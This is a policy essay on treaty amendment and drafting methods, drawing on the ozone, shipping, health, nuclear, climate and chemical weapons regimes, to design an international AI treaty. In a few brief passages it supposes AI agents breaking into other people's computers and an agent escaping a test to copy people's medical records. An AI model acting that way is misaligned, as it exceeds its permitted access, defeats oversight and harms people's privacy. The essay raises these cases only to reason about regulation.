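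The parties can also adjust the limits on any listed substance. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* reproduces the clause that makes adjustments binding on all parties, normally six months after official notice. A government that loses the vote can't opt out without leaving the treaty. The parties first adjusted the limits in London on 29 June 1990, and the new limits took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They tightened the limits again in Copenhagen in November 1992. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*, these adjustments also bound all parties.

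The two adjustments turned the original plan into a phase-out. The table shows how much of its 1986 CFC consumption an industrialised country could keep, apart from a few essential uses:

| Year | 1987 text | After London | After Copenhagen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The Montreal Protocol requires the parties to reassess its controls at least every four years, with the help of expert panels. When governments signed it, researchers had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The first panels reported in 1989 that chlorine in the atmosphere would keep rising even if every country met its target.

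Suppose the atmosphere holds 1,000 units of a gas and loses 1 percent of it a year, while factories emit 50 units a year. The total grows by 40 units a year. If emissions were halved to 25 units, the total would still grow by 15 a year. Emissions would have to fall by 80 percent, to 10 units, to stop the increase.

A separate panel on technology judged that industry could stop using nearly all CFCs by 2000. Its members included engineers from companies that used the chemicals, who knew which substitutes worked. These engineers had a commercial interest in the answer, but here it didn't stop them from supporting deep cuts.

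The parties can correct small details in the same way. In 1995 they tightened a limit on HCFCs, a temporary substitute for CFCs, by replacing the words "three point one" with "two point eight", as *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records. The limit was a country's 1989 HCFC consumption plus that percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption. For a country that had consumed 100,000 tonnes of CFCs and 1,000 of HCFCs in 1989, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, the limit fell from 4,100 tonnes to 3,800.

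Adding a new chemical is slower because it needs an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. At the London meeting, governments also adopted an amendment to control carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, two solvents missing from the original list. It took effect in August 1992, 17 months after the adjustment. The last party to ratify all four of the amendments adopted in the 1990s did so in 2014.

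The same restriction caused trouble with hydrofluorocarbons. These gases replaced CFCs and don't harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties could not add them by adjustment, so the phase-down that governments agreed to in Kigali in 2016 needed ratification. It took effect in 2019, and the United States ratified it in 2022.

The London Amendment also changed who could block an adjustment. Originally, a two-thirds majority had to include countries with at least half of all consumption, which favoured the biggest users. The new rule, in a text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, requires that majority to include most developing countries and most industrialised countries that vote. For example, if all 60 developing countries and 10 of 40 industrialised countries voted for an adjustment, it would have a two-thirds majority but fail because most industrialised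 countries opposed it. In practice, the parties have agreed on adjustments by consensus.

### When silence counts as acceptance

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, switched to tacit acceptance after its old amendment procedure failed. Governments adopted six amendments to the 1960 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) between 1966 and 1973. Each needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and none received it, according to IMO's *Conventions*. In 1974 governments put all six into a new convention.

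Under the new convention, parties that did not reply to a proposed amendment were counted as accepting it. Suppose a treaty has 150 parties, of which 80 accept an amendment, 10 object and 60 never reply. The amendment fails under the old procedure, which requires 100 acceptances, but succeeds under tacit acceptance because the 10 objectors are far fewer than a third of the parties.

Article VIII, reproduced in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, sets out how the convention is amended. The IMO circulates a proposal at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it. If two thirds of the parties voting approve, governments have between one and two years to object. The amendment fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that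 hasn't objected, though a government can give itself an extra year. Changes to the convention's main articles still need explicit acceptance by two thirds of the parties.

If a country objects to an amendment, other countries don't have to recognise its ship certificates on the matters the amendment covers. This could cause trouble for its ships in foreign ports, so shipowners have a reason to want their government to accept the amendment.

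Tacit acceptance speeds up a treaty amendment only after it has been adopted. In April 2025, IMO members approved a draft framework that would limit greenhouse gas emissions from ship fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. They planned to adopt it that October as an amendment to MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reported that the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed requiring explicit acceptance. Members adjourned for a year without voting on that proposal. On 4 December 2026 they put off adoption again, although most countries supported the core design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

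### Opting out of new health rules

The International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks, bind 197 parties. An amendment binds every party that does not reject it or enter a reservation by a deadline. By contrast, the WHO's separate Pandemic Agreement needs ratification (South Centre, 2025).

The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, adopted a large set of amendments on 1 June 2024. They include a new highest alert level, the "pandemic emergency". The WHO notified governments on 19 September, which gave them ten months to object, and the amendments took effect a year after the notice. Britain used the ten months for a domestic review and accepted all the amendments, according to a written answer published by the UK Parliament.

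Eleven governments rejected the amendments, but seven of them said they needed parliamentary approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. To speed up revision, the Assembly had shortened the period for objections from 18 months to ten in 2022, and the shorter period probably led to some of these rejections.

Four countries had also rejected the shorter timetable. As a result, three versions of the regulations were in force at once. *Update from the World Health Organization* (Shideed and Barragán Montes) lists 184 parties under the newest text, nine under the 2022 version and four under an older one. These numbers change as governments finish their reviews. If the WHO declares a pandemic emergency, it isn't clear what the declaration would mean for countries that have never accepted the term. Still, more than 90 percent of the parties were using the new rules less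 than two years after adoption, which is very fast for a global agreement.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A treaty that will expire forces governments to decide whether they still want it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was to run for 25 years from 1970, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995 they made it permanent. To win support for this, the nuclear powers accepted a stronger review process and the goal of a test ban treaty.

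Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still meet every five years to review it, but the 2015 and 2022 reviews both ended without an agreed final document. Countries without nuclear weapons arguably had more influence over the treaty while they could still refuse to extend it.

Expiry can also remove a rule that most people wanted to keep. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed a single extension of up to five years. The two governments used it in 2021, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. An expiry date is risky where relations between the main parties may worsen, as they could between the United States and China on AI. An expiry date is safer in a technical annex, especially if the old number stays in force until the parties agree on a new one.

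Treaty reviews have a mixed record. The ozone treaty's reviews repeatedly led to tighter limits, while the climate convention's review of its country lists could not add a country that refused. One difference is that the ozone parties could act on an assessment at the same meeting, by a vote that bound everyone. These two well-known cases can't show how often treaty reviews lead to change.

### Consent, backsliding and certainty

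Opt-outs answer the obvious objection to fast revision, which is that it binds a country to a rule its parliament never approved. When the United States rejected the health amendments, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the decision protected American sovereignty and called the wording vague, according to Dawn's *US rejects WHO global pandemic response accord*. Because the regulations allowed the United States to refuse, the case supports opt-outs more than it counts against fast revision.

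The objection is stronger against the ozone treaty, which has no opt-out. Its defenders can answer that every UN member accepted the procedure by ratifying the treaty. But that power is fairly narrow, covering chemicals already on a list. Governments would have to concede much more to accept a broad power to change any AI rule.

International obligations may also have little force in domestic law. In 2006 a US appeals court ruled that later decisions by the ozone treaty's parties about exemptions for a pesticide were not law that American courts could enforce. A country that agrees to fast revision therefore needs legislation that lets its regulators apply the changes.

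Some critics of the shipping framework also objected to leaving important future rules to the IMO's secretariat instead of its member states, according to King & Spalding's *Impacts of postponed IMO vote on global carbon pricing rules on shipping*. Treaties can reduce this problem by letting experts propose changes and governments vote on them.

Governments can also use revision to weaken a rule. At the December talks, IMO members approved a compromise text as the basis for further negotiations. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the text would replace two sets of emission targets with one, at least at first, and leave the new targets open. Shipping companies could also comply by investing in clean projects that might earn them a profit. The measures would begin in 2029 at the earliest instead of 2027.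 The original framework was never in force, but the case shows how a reopened text can lose much of its strength.

One precaution is to make a treaty's restrictions harder to loosen than to tighten. This works well for CFCs, because nobody expects them to prove harmless to ozone. It works less well for an AI threshold, because a class of models that looks dangerous in 2026 may turn out to be safe, and the treaty would then keep an unnecessary restriction.

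Companies worry that frequent changes will leave them unsure which rules apply, but the evidence on this point partly favours fast procedures. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), from the shipping industry association BIMCO, defends tacit acceptance because it gives companies a known starting date, whereas nobody can predict when enough countries will ratify a new convention. Explicit acceptance would also have disrupted the shipping framework's timetable, which began immediately after the 16-month waiting period.

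The IMO has nevertheless slowed its amendments to give companies more stability. *Guidance on entry into force of amendments to the 1974 SOLAS Convention* describes a four-year cycle for bringing amendments into force, which members had let lapse and then restored, with exceptions for mistakes and other compelling reasons. Since the normal minimum wait is 18 months, an amendment adopted just too late for one date could wait five and a half years. That may be tolerable for ships that last for decades, but an AI model can be obsolete within a year.

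### What made the ozone case easier

Adjustment by vote worked well partly because the ozone problem suited it. A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. Several of these companies could sell substitutes, and a phase-out created a market for those substitutes. Richer countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch, and parties restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside the treaty.

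The target was also easy to measure, because governments could count tonnes produced and scientists could check the total by sampling the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The United Nations (2018) reported that the ozone layer is healing and should recover around mid-century.

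Frontier AI, like CFCs, has few leading producers. But AI companies have no substitute that would let them keep their profits while giving up the dangerous product, and outsiders can't detect a secret training run by sampling the air, as they can with CFC emissions. Governments also have no agreed measure of AI's danger to put in a treaty's annex. A good voting procedure would therefore help them correct an AI rule, but they would still have to work out what the correct rule was.

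### An annex for AI

An AI treaty could keep its basic duties in a main text that changes only by ratification, and put thresholds and test methods in annexes. A technical body would propose changes to the annexes, and the parties would vote on them.

Some draft AI treaties already include revision procedures. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the compute threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft goes further by letting a technical body adjust the treaty's limits. The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think thresholds may need revision as often as every couple of months. That is too often for most diplomatic meetings, so the parties would almost certainly have to delegate the revisions to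 experts.

Framework conventions are less flexible than their supporters sometimes suggest, because each protocol normally needs its own ratification. Kyoto was a protocol to a framework convention, and its Doha Amendment took eight years to enter into force. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend listing possible protocols in advance, with timelines for negotiating them, and a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others lists nine. A framework convention for AI would also need a fast amendment clause in each protocol.

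The gains in training efficiency that Patel and Han measured from 2019 to 2025 give a rough idea of how much speed matters. They averaged about 1.9 times a year. If that rate continued, developers could do this much more with the same computation by the time a new threshold took effect:

| Time to revise | Comparable procedure | Gain in efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 months | First ozone adjustment | 1.5 times |
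| 2 years | Tacit acceptance at its slower end | 3.5 times |
| 8 years | Doha Amendment | About 150 times |

A tacit acceptance clause with a three-month deadline for objections might be fast enough, but its drafters would have to consider who could block a change. Under the SOLAS rule, countries with half of world shipping tonnage can block an amendment, and no single country comes close to that share. If an AI treaty copied the rule but measured computing power instead of tonnage, the United States could probably block any amendment alone.

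Opt-outs would also do more damage than they do under health rules, since the most dangerous developer might be based in the one country that rejected a testing requirement. The treaty could discourage objections, as SOLAS does, by letting other countries refuse to recognise the objector's safety certificates. Similarly, Robert Trager and others propose an international organisation, also described by Scholefield and colleagues, that would certify countries meeting its standards. Certified countries would then restrict trade in AI products with the rest. These restrictions would put more pressure on a small exporter than on the United States or China, whose models companies around the world already use.

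## Procedural and substantive obligations

A faster amendment procedure helps governments correct a rule that has gone wrong. They can also choose duties that are less likely to go wrong. A *substantive obligation* requires someone to reach or avoid a stated result, such as staying below a limit. A *procedural obligation* requires them to follow a process, such as assessing, reporting or consulting, and leaves the result open. For AI, the two might look like this:

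| Subject | Substantive obligation | Procedural obligation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Do not train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Before training, assess the risks, report them and explain the precautions |
| Release | Do not release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon | Test for that ability and give the results to a regulator |
| Accidents | Keep AI agents out of other people's computers | Report any break-in within three days |

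A developer that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP breaks the substantive training rule however careful it is, but under the procedural rule it can go ahead once it has assessed the risks and explained its plans. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is within the substantive limit, but an assessment might reveal the danger.

International courts treat procedural and substantive obligations separately. Argentina sued Uruguay over a pulp mill on the river between them, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice ruled that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform Argentina and negotiate before authorising the mill. But the court also found that Argentina had not proved that the mill polluted the river unlawfully. It said that its finding of a procedural breach was sufficient redress, and the mill kept running.

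### Why a duty to report ages more slowly

A duty to assess risks with the best available methods, like the one in the EU's Code of Practice, can stay in force when tests change, so countries don't have to ratify an amendment each time.

An unnecessary reporting requirement also wastes far less than an unnecessary ban. But the rules still have to specify which developers must report, and a compute threshold used for this can go out of date like any other.

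Reports can supply the knowledge needed to set limits later. For example, they might show that serious incidents depend less on training computation than on how long an agent works unsupervised, so that a limit on computation would have been the wrong rule. Casper and colleagues made a similar case for evidence-seeking measures. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, some of whom had written the article that Casper's group criticised, reached much the same position in *Science* in 2025. They argued that policy should generate evidence as well as follow it, through testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for outside researchers.

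Voluntary reports can mislead. Suppose a careful company has 10 incidents and reports 9, while a careless one has 40 and reports 4. A regulator who relied on the reports would conclude that the careful company was more than twice as dangerous as the careless one. A reporting duty therefore needs inspections or protected whistleblowers, so that hiding an incident is riskier than reporting it.

### Principles first, protocols later

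Framework conventions apply this idea to a whole treaty. Villalobos and Maas write in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that these conventions usually contain shared objectives, broad commitments, and bodies that keep the parties negotiating. The commitments, though vague at first, bind states from the start. Protocols then add detailed duties, and usually only parties to the convention can join them.

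Villalobos and Maas cite the Collingridge dilemma as a reason to use a framework convention for AI. A single detailed treaty, perhaps rushed and full of compromises, could lock in poor rules for decades. A framework convention would leave room to write better rules later. It might also prevent the United States and China from building rival governance systems, one concerned mainly with model safety and the other with sharing AI's benefits.

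The drawback is that the protocols may come very late:

| Framework convention | Took effect | Later agreement | Took effect | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ozone | 1988 | Montreal Protocol | 1989 | 4 months |
| Biodiversity | 1993 | Cartagena Protocol | 2003 | 10 years |
| Biodiversity | 1993 | Nagoya Protocol | 2014 | 21 years |
| Climate | 1994 | Kyoto Protocol | 2005 | 11 years |
| Climate | 1994 | Paris Agreement | 2016 | 22 years |

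These gaps partly reflect when governments chose to start negotiating. Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol less than four years after the climate convention took effect, then took more than seven years to get enough ratifications to bring it into force. The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whom Villalobos and Maas cite, says governments tend to choose a framework convention because they are already deadlocked. If so, the same disagreement might have delayed the protocols whatever form the first treaty took.

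In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar reports that Balakrishnan also suggested an institution to set common technical standards, citing the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency as examples. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, similarly called for a common legal framework.

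Singapore has not published a draft, so the balance between procedural and substantive obligations is still open. Two days before Balakrishnan's speech, another Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, said countries with different rules could agree on evaluation, incident reporting and communication (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Each is mostly procedural, but Balakrishnan also wanted clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, which would be substantive.

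At the Asia Society that week, IANS reported, Balakrishnan asked whether the world needed a UN convention on AI and mentioned the agreements on the law of the sea and on climate change. Those agreements also take different approaches. The law of the sea convention set detailed limits on seabed mining before any mining had begun, while the climate convention set up a process and left the limits for later.

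### What procedure achieved for the climate

The climate convention of 1992 required governments to estimate their emissions, report on their policies and meet regularly. Industrialised countries also agreed to aim to return to their 1990 emissions by 2000, but the wording was so loose that this was hard to enforce. The Kyoto Protocol then added binding targets, but only for some countries.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 returned to procedural obligations. Each country must submit a climate plan every five years, explain it and report on progress, but has no legal duty to meet its target. In the last hours of the talks, negotiators changed "shall" to "should" in the sentence on rich countries' targets, because the American government could not have got a binding target through the Senate.

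Annual fossil carbon dioxide emissions have grown from roughly 22 billion tonnes in 1992 to about 38 billion. Procedural obligations didn't bring early cuts, but they did produce national figures that others could check and a regular occasion for asking governments to do more. The UN's environment programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming this century, down from the 3 to 3.5 °C projected when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Cheaper solar panels and batteries probably explain much of that improvement, and nobody can say with confidence how much the treaty added.

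Governments don't always carry out even the procedure. About 95 percent of the parties missed the February 2025 deadline for their new plans.

If climate negotiators had insisted on binding limits in 1992, they might have ended up with a smaller treaty or none. The US Senate opposed limits that exempted developing countries, and developing countries refused to accept limits of their own. But Villalobos and Maas also cite research attributing slow emissions cuts partly to the convention's lack of concrete duties, and they warn that some governments treat a minimum duty as all they need to do.

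### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, already has a framework convention on AI, which it began considering in 2019. According to Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 feasibility study by the Council's experts gave three reasons for choosing this form. The first was that detailed duties might be premature, which is Collingridge's problem of missing knowledge. The others were that states would be more willing to join and that rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

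Most of the duties in the Council of Europe (2024) text are procedural. Governments must have measures to identify, document, monitor and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must require testing before first use "where appropriate". Each must report on its implementation within two years of joining, and regularly after that. Article 16 requires a government to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with those values, so it can comply even if it decides against a ban.

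The treaty has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although other international law still binds them. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That condition could matter after the incidents of 2026. If an agent escaped from a test and copied people's medical records, a government could hardly argue that the test had no potential to affect their privacy.

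The other big gap is in the treaty's coverage of private companies. The treaty applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government chooses whether to apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly noted this unequal treatment in April 2024, before the final vote, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

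Governments have made different choices about how to apply the treaty to companies. According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will rely on its AI Act, so the treaty probably adds little for companies there, and any gaps in the Act may carry over to how the EU applies the treaty.

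Stoyanova found that the treaty's level of protection fell during negotiations, partly because negotiators chose to regulate companies only indirectly. But she argues that omitting fixed risk categories like those in the EU's AI Act doesn't necessarily weaken the treaty's duties. The omission also means the treaty has no list of high-risk uses that could go out of date.

That is fortunate, because the treaty is extremely hard to amend. Under Article 28 (Council of Europe, 2024), an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. Suppose each party has a 95 percent chance of accepting an amendment within five years, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is 36 percent with 20 parties and 13 percent with 40. Under the Kyoto Protocol's rule, which required acceptance by three quarters of the parties, the amendment would almost certainly pass in both cases.

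A government can leave the treaty with little more than three months' notice, which is much faster than the parties can jointly fix a mistake in it. The treaty provides for meetings at which the parties consider amendments and additions, and its preamble mentions "further instruments" on specific issues, but it sets no date for a review and lists no protocols to negotiate. Even its definition of an AI system can change only if every party accepts the change.

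The treaty had still not taken effect in late October 2026. Its vague duties may have made it easier to sign, and by then it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. But only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the EU isn't a member. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it would not take effect before April 2027, almost eight years after work on it began.

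### Does procedure change what companies do?

Regulators outside AI have tried this approach for decades. In 2003 Cary Coglianese and David Lazer called it *management-based regulation*. The regulator requires each company to study its own risks and plan how to reduce them, instead of prescribing a technology or a result. Food companies, for example, must identify the points in production where contamination could occur and monitor them.

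Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach would work best where companies differ so much that one technical rule won't suit them all, and where regulators struggle to measure the result they want. Both conditions fit frontier AI well. They were more cautious about companies whose interests conflict with the public's, because such a company may write a good plan and then ignore it.

One of the best tests comes from American pollution laws. Massachusetts and several other states required factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals, generally without requiring them to carry out the plans. Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 factories in states with and without such laws. Factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases by around 30 percent more than the others, although the effect seems to have faded after about six years.

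This is encouraging, but it may overstate what to expect from AI companies. A factory that wastes less solvent saves money, so managers had a reason to use what they learned. An AI company that finds a dangerous ability in its new model may have to delay the release and lose customers, so planning is less likely to change its behaviour unless someone else sees the plan and can act on it.

Environmental impact assessment has had more mixed results. Since 1970, US federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, but the law doesn't require them to choose the least harmful option. Many other countries have copied the law. In a 2004 review of the research, Matthew Cashmore and colleagues found that assessments usually had only a limited influence on whether and how projects went ahead. Assessments can still lead to useful design changes, and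 they give opponents information they would otherwise lack.

The predictions are often inaccurate. Ralf Buckley compared quantified predictions in Australian assessments with what later happened and found an average accuracy of 44 percent, and only 33 percent where the damage exceeded the forecast. Predictions can be checked this way only if somebody measures the effects afterwards, so an AI assessment duty should require developers to record specific predictions and compare them with how the model behaves in use.

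Procedure can also be slow. Full environmental impact statements that US agencies completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. An assessment that long would in effect ban a new AI model, whatever the findings.

### When paperwork takes the place of limits

A company can follow every step of a required procedure without learning anything from it. BP's plan for an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses among the animals to protect, though none live there, and named a wildlife expert who had died years earlier. Regulators approved the plan before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Several other oil companies had nearly identical plans, some of which also mentioned walruses.

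AI companies could also produce long risk reports that nobody checks. The reports might even do harm if a government cites them as proof that it has the problem under control. Companies that oppose a limit can keep asking for one more round of reporting, and under procedural rules there is no obvious point at which to refuse them.

Some mistakes leave regulators no chance to learn from them. Suppose a regulator wants to see five serious incidents before setting a limit, and each has a 2 percent chance of becoming an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10 percent. Villalobos and Maas doubt that governments can safely begin with broad, unspecific duties on AI, since some of its harms may arrive sooner or be harder to repair than those of climate change.

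Assessment before training reduces this danger only if someone can stop the training. A rule could require developers to report their plans and then wait, say, 60 days before starting. The treaty in the pulp mill case worked somewhat like this. The court held that Uruguay could not build while the two countries were negotiating, but could build once the negotiating period had ended without agreement. A waiting period gives a regulator time to act, but a separate rule has to give it the power to do so.

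### A few prohibitions with procedure around them

Villalobos and Maas therefore favour a hybrid treaty, with specific duties where states already agree and open commitments elsewhere. They also want the treaty to include basic verification from the start, which the parties could develop without a new protocol, and to reward compliance with access to markets or AI benefits.

A treaty that mixes procedural and substantive obligations can still leave the issues it defers unresolved. The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste set detailed rules for shipments but left liability to a later protocol. Governments adopted that protocol in 1999, but by 2025 it still had too few ratifications to take effect.

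Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026), by the former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio, proposes a similar mixture. Countries would make commitments and update them regularly, as under the Paris Agreement, but the treaty would add compulsory incident reporting, independent testing of dangerous systems and thresholds for closer scrutiny. Technical bodies would review each part, and political bodies could impose consequences on countries that ignored their commitments. Palacio doesn't explain why the United States and China would accept those consequences, which the Paris Agreement avoided so that more countries would join.

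The choice of prohibitions matters more than their number. In 2024, Villalobos and Maas suggested several red lines, including a ban on highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks are now ordinary commercial products, so a treaty with that wording might already prohibit software that millions of people use, or governments might have stopped enforcing it.

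A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons would probably last much longer, because it doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, and better test results would be unlikely to change many governments' minds. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision, but they made no binding agreement. Compliance would be difficult to verify, because no nuclear power wants inspectors examining its command systems.

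Most proposed AI limits fall between these examples. A ban on releasing models that could help a novice make a biological weapon has a goal that should last, but somebody must decide which models it covers. The treaty could put the ban in its main text and leave testing to procedural rules. Developers would then have to keep testing for the danger with up-to-date methods, and a positive result would trigger the ban.

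A treaty could set a deadline so that procedural obligations don't postpone limits forever. For example, the parties might have three years to study incident reports and agree on a limit for autonomous agents. If they didn't agree, a provisional limit written into the treaty would apply. This resembles a triggered commitment, but the trigger is a date, so nobody could dispute whether it had arrived. The provisional limit would still be a guess made three years earlier. It would have to be strict enough that companies wanted a better one, but tolerable enough that governments would sign the treaty.

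## Technology-neutral and technology-specific drafting

Drafters must specify what each obligation applies to. A *technology-specific rule* names a technique or a technical property, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. A *technology-neutral rule* describes purposes, functions or effects, so it should still apply when engineers find another way to do the same thing.

### What "neutral" can mean

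*Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (Reed, 2007) found that supporters of neutrality often mean different things by it. Some want the law to treat competing techniques equally, for example by giving an electronic signature the same force as one in ink. Others want rules about effects, such as a limit on car exhaust emissions instead of a requirement to fit a particular filter. Legislators may also want wording that lasts, which is why the US Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed".

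These aims can conflict. A limit on carbon dioxide from the exhaust pipe is a rule about effects, but it favours electric cars because it doesn't count emissions from power stations. A numerical limit can also go out of date as quickly as a rule about filters.

*Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Koops, 2006) describes a trade-off between wording that lasts and wording that makes the law's requirements clear. Koops would mix abstract and concrete rules at different levels of legislation and evaluate them periodically. Some regulators do this on a small scale. According to *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015), they require a result and then give examples of technologies that achieve it, because small companies may otherwise have to guess how to comply.

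### Old technology behind neutral words

A law can assume a particular technology without naming it. Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and that many countries' traffic laws make it an offence to leave a car unattended. Few people would have seen these rules as choices about technology before ships and cars could steer themselves.

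In *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, Birnhack looked for such assumptions in the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. He found the directive more neutral than one might expect of a text rooted in laws of the early 1970s, but still concluded that pure neutrality is largely a myth. For example, the directive puts most duties on a "controller", who decides why and how to process personal data. That suits a company with its own database better than a website where millions of people post photographs of one another.

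*Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (Greenberg, 2016) criticises the technology-neutral wording of American copyright law. *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (Linford, 2016) summarises Greenberg's argument that legislators can't predict what it will cost to apply an old rule to a new technology. They also tend to assume that a neutral law needs no updating, so companies spend years in court over what it covers. Judges disagree about whether to look at how a technology works or at what it does, and the outcome often protects established businesses. Greenberg adds that lasting wording can also lock in the values of the people who wrote it after most others have changed their minds.

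Greenberg would list categories of technology in the law and have an agency decide which category each new technology belongs in. Linford accepts much of his criticism of technology-neutral drafting but thinks his proposal would tie the law even more closely to old technology. Courts would also have to interpret the boundaries of many categories instead of one broad rule.

Broad wording can also cover too much. Chesterman points out that under a literal reading of a US computer crime law from the 1980s, people could be jailed for sharing a password with a spouse. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that judges adapt general laws better than legislators can write new ones for each technology. But judges can be slow. The US Supreme Court did not substantially narrow the computer crime law until 2021, and an AI treaty might have no court to interpret it.

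### A ban on purposes and a list of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses both styles of drafting. It bans all toxic chemicals, and the ingredients for making them, unless they are intended for permitted purposes, such as industry, medicine or law enforcement, and their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Diplomats call this the general-purpose criterion. It allows water companies to keep chlorine but forbids armies to use it as a weapon.

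The treaty also has three lists, called schedules, that identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures", according to the definitions published by the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the treaty. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a chemical intended as a weapon is illegal whether or not it is listed.

Novichoks, nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, tested this structure. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but did not try to add them to the schedules. According to Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, these governments feared exposing their intelligence sources and helping others make the chemicals. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, in Salisbury, England. A woman later died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that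 contained the same substance. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

The attack was illegal under the treaty's general ban even though no schedule covered Novichoks. But because they were unlisted, governments did not have to declare where they made them or open those sites to routine inspection. Listing a chemical in Schedule 1, the strictest schedule, imposes both duties, with an exemption for laboratories that make less than 100 grams of such chemicals a year for research or medicine.

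Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed new entries to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules in October 2018. Russia objected and offered its own, then dropped a group of chemicals that other countries disputed. The parties approved both proposals on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect for every party on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW (2019). They took effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack and were the first changes to the schedules since the treaty took effect in 1997.

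The two proposals also differed in how specific they were. The three countries described whole families of chemicals, each with a fixed core and four places where a chemist could attach various groups of atoms. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, counts 880 options for each of two places and 386,760 combinations for the other two:

880 × 880 × 386,760 = about 300 billion possible chemicals

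Russia's entries for the same families covered seven. The broad entries are much harder to evade by changing a few atoms, though they may include some chemicals that are not very toxic.

Even so, in August 2020, less than three months after the new schedules took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with an unlisted Novichok that combined features of two of the new entries. That April, Costanzi and Koblentz had urged governments to add a missing family of agents that seems to fit this description.

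The general ban covered this poisoning too, but that did not settle who was responsible. In October 2021, 45 countries formally put questions to Russia, which replied with documents that did not address them. Kelle also points out that officials often can't tell what someone intends to do with a chemical. The condition about quantities helps, because a laboratory with a tonne of nerve agent can't plausibly say it is for research.

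Governments can also disagree about permitted purposes. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an incapacitating gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the use of chemicals for law enforcement, and its parties did not decide until December 2021 that this exception does not cover spraying such drugs into the air.

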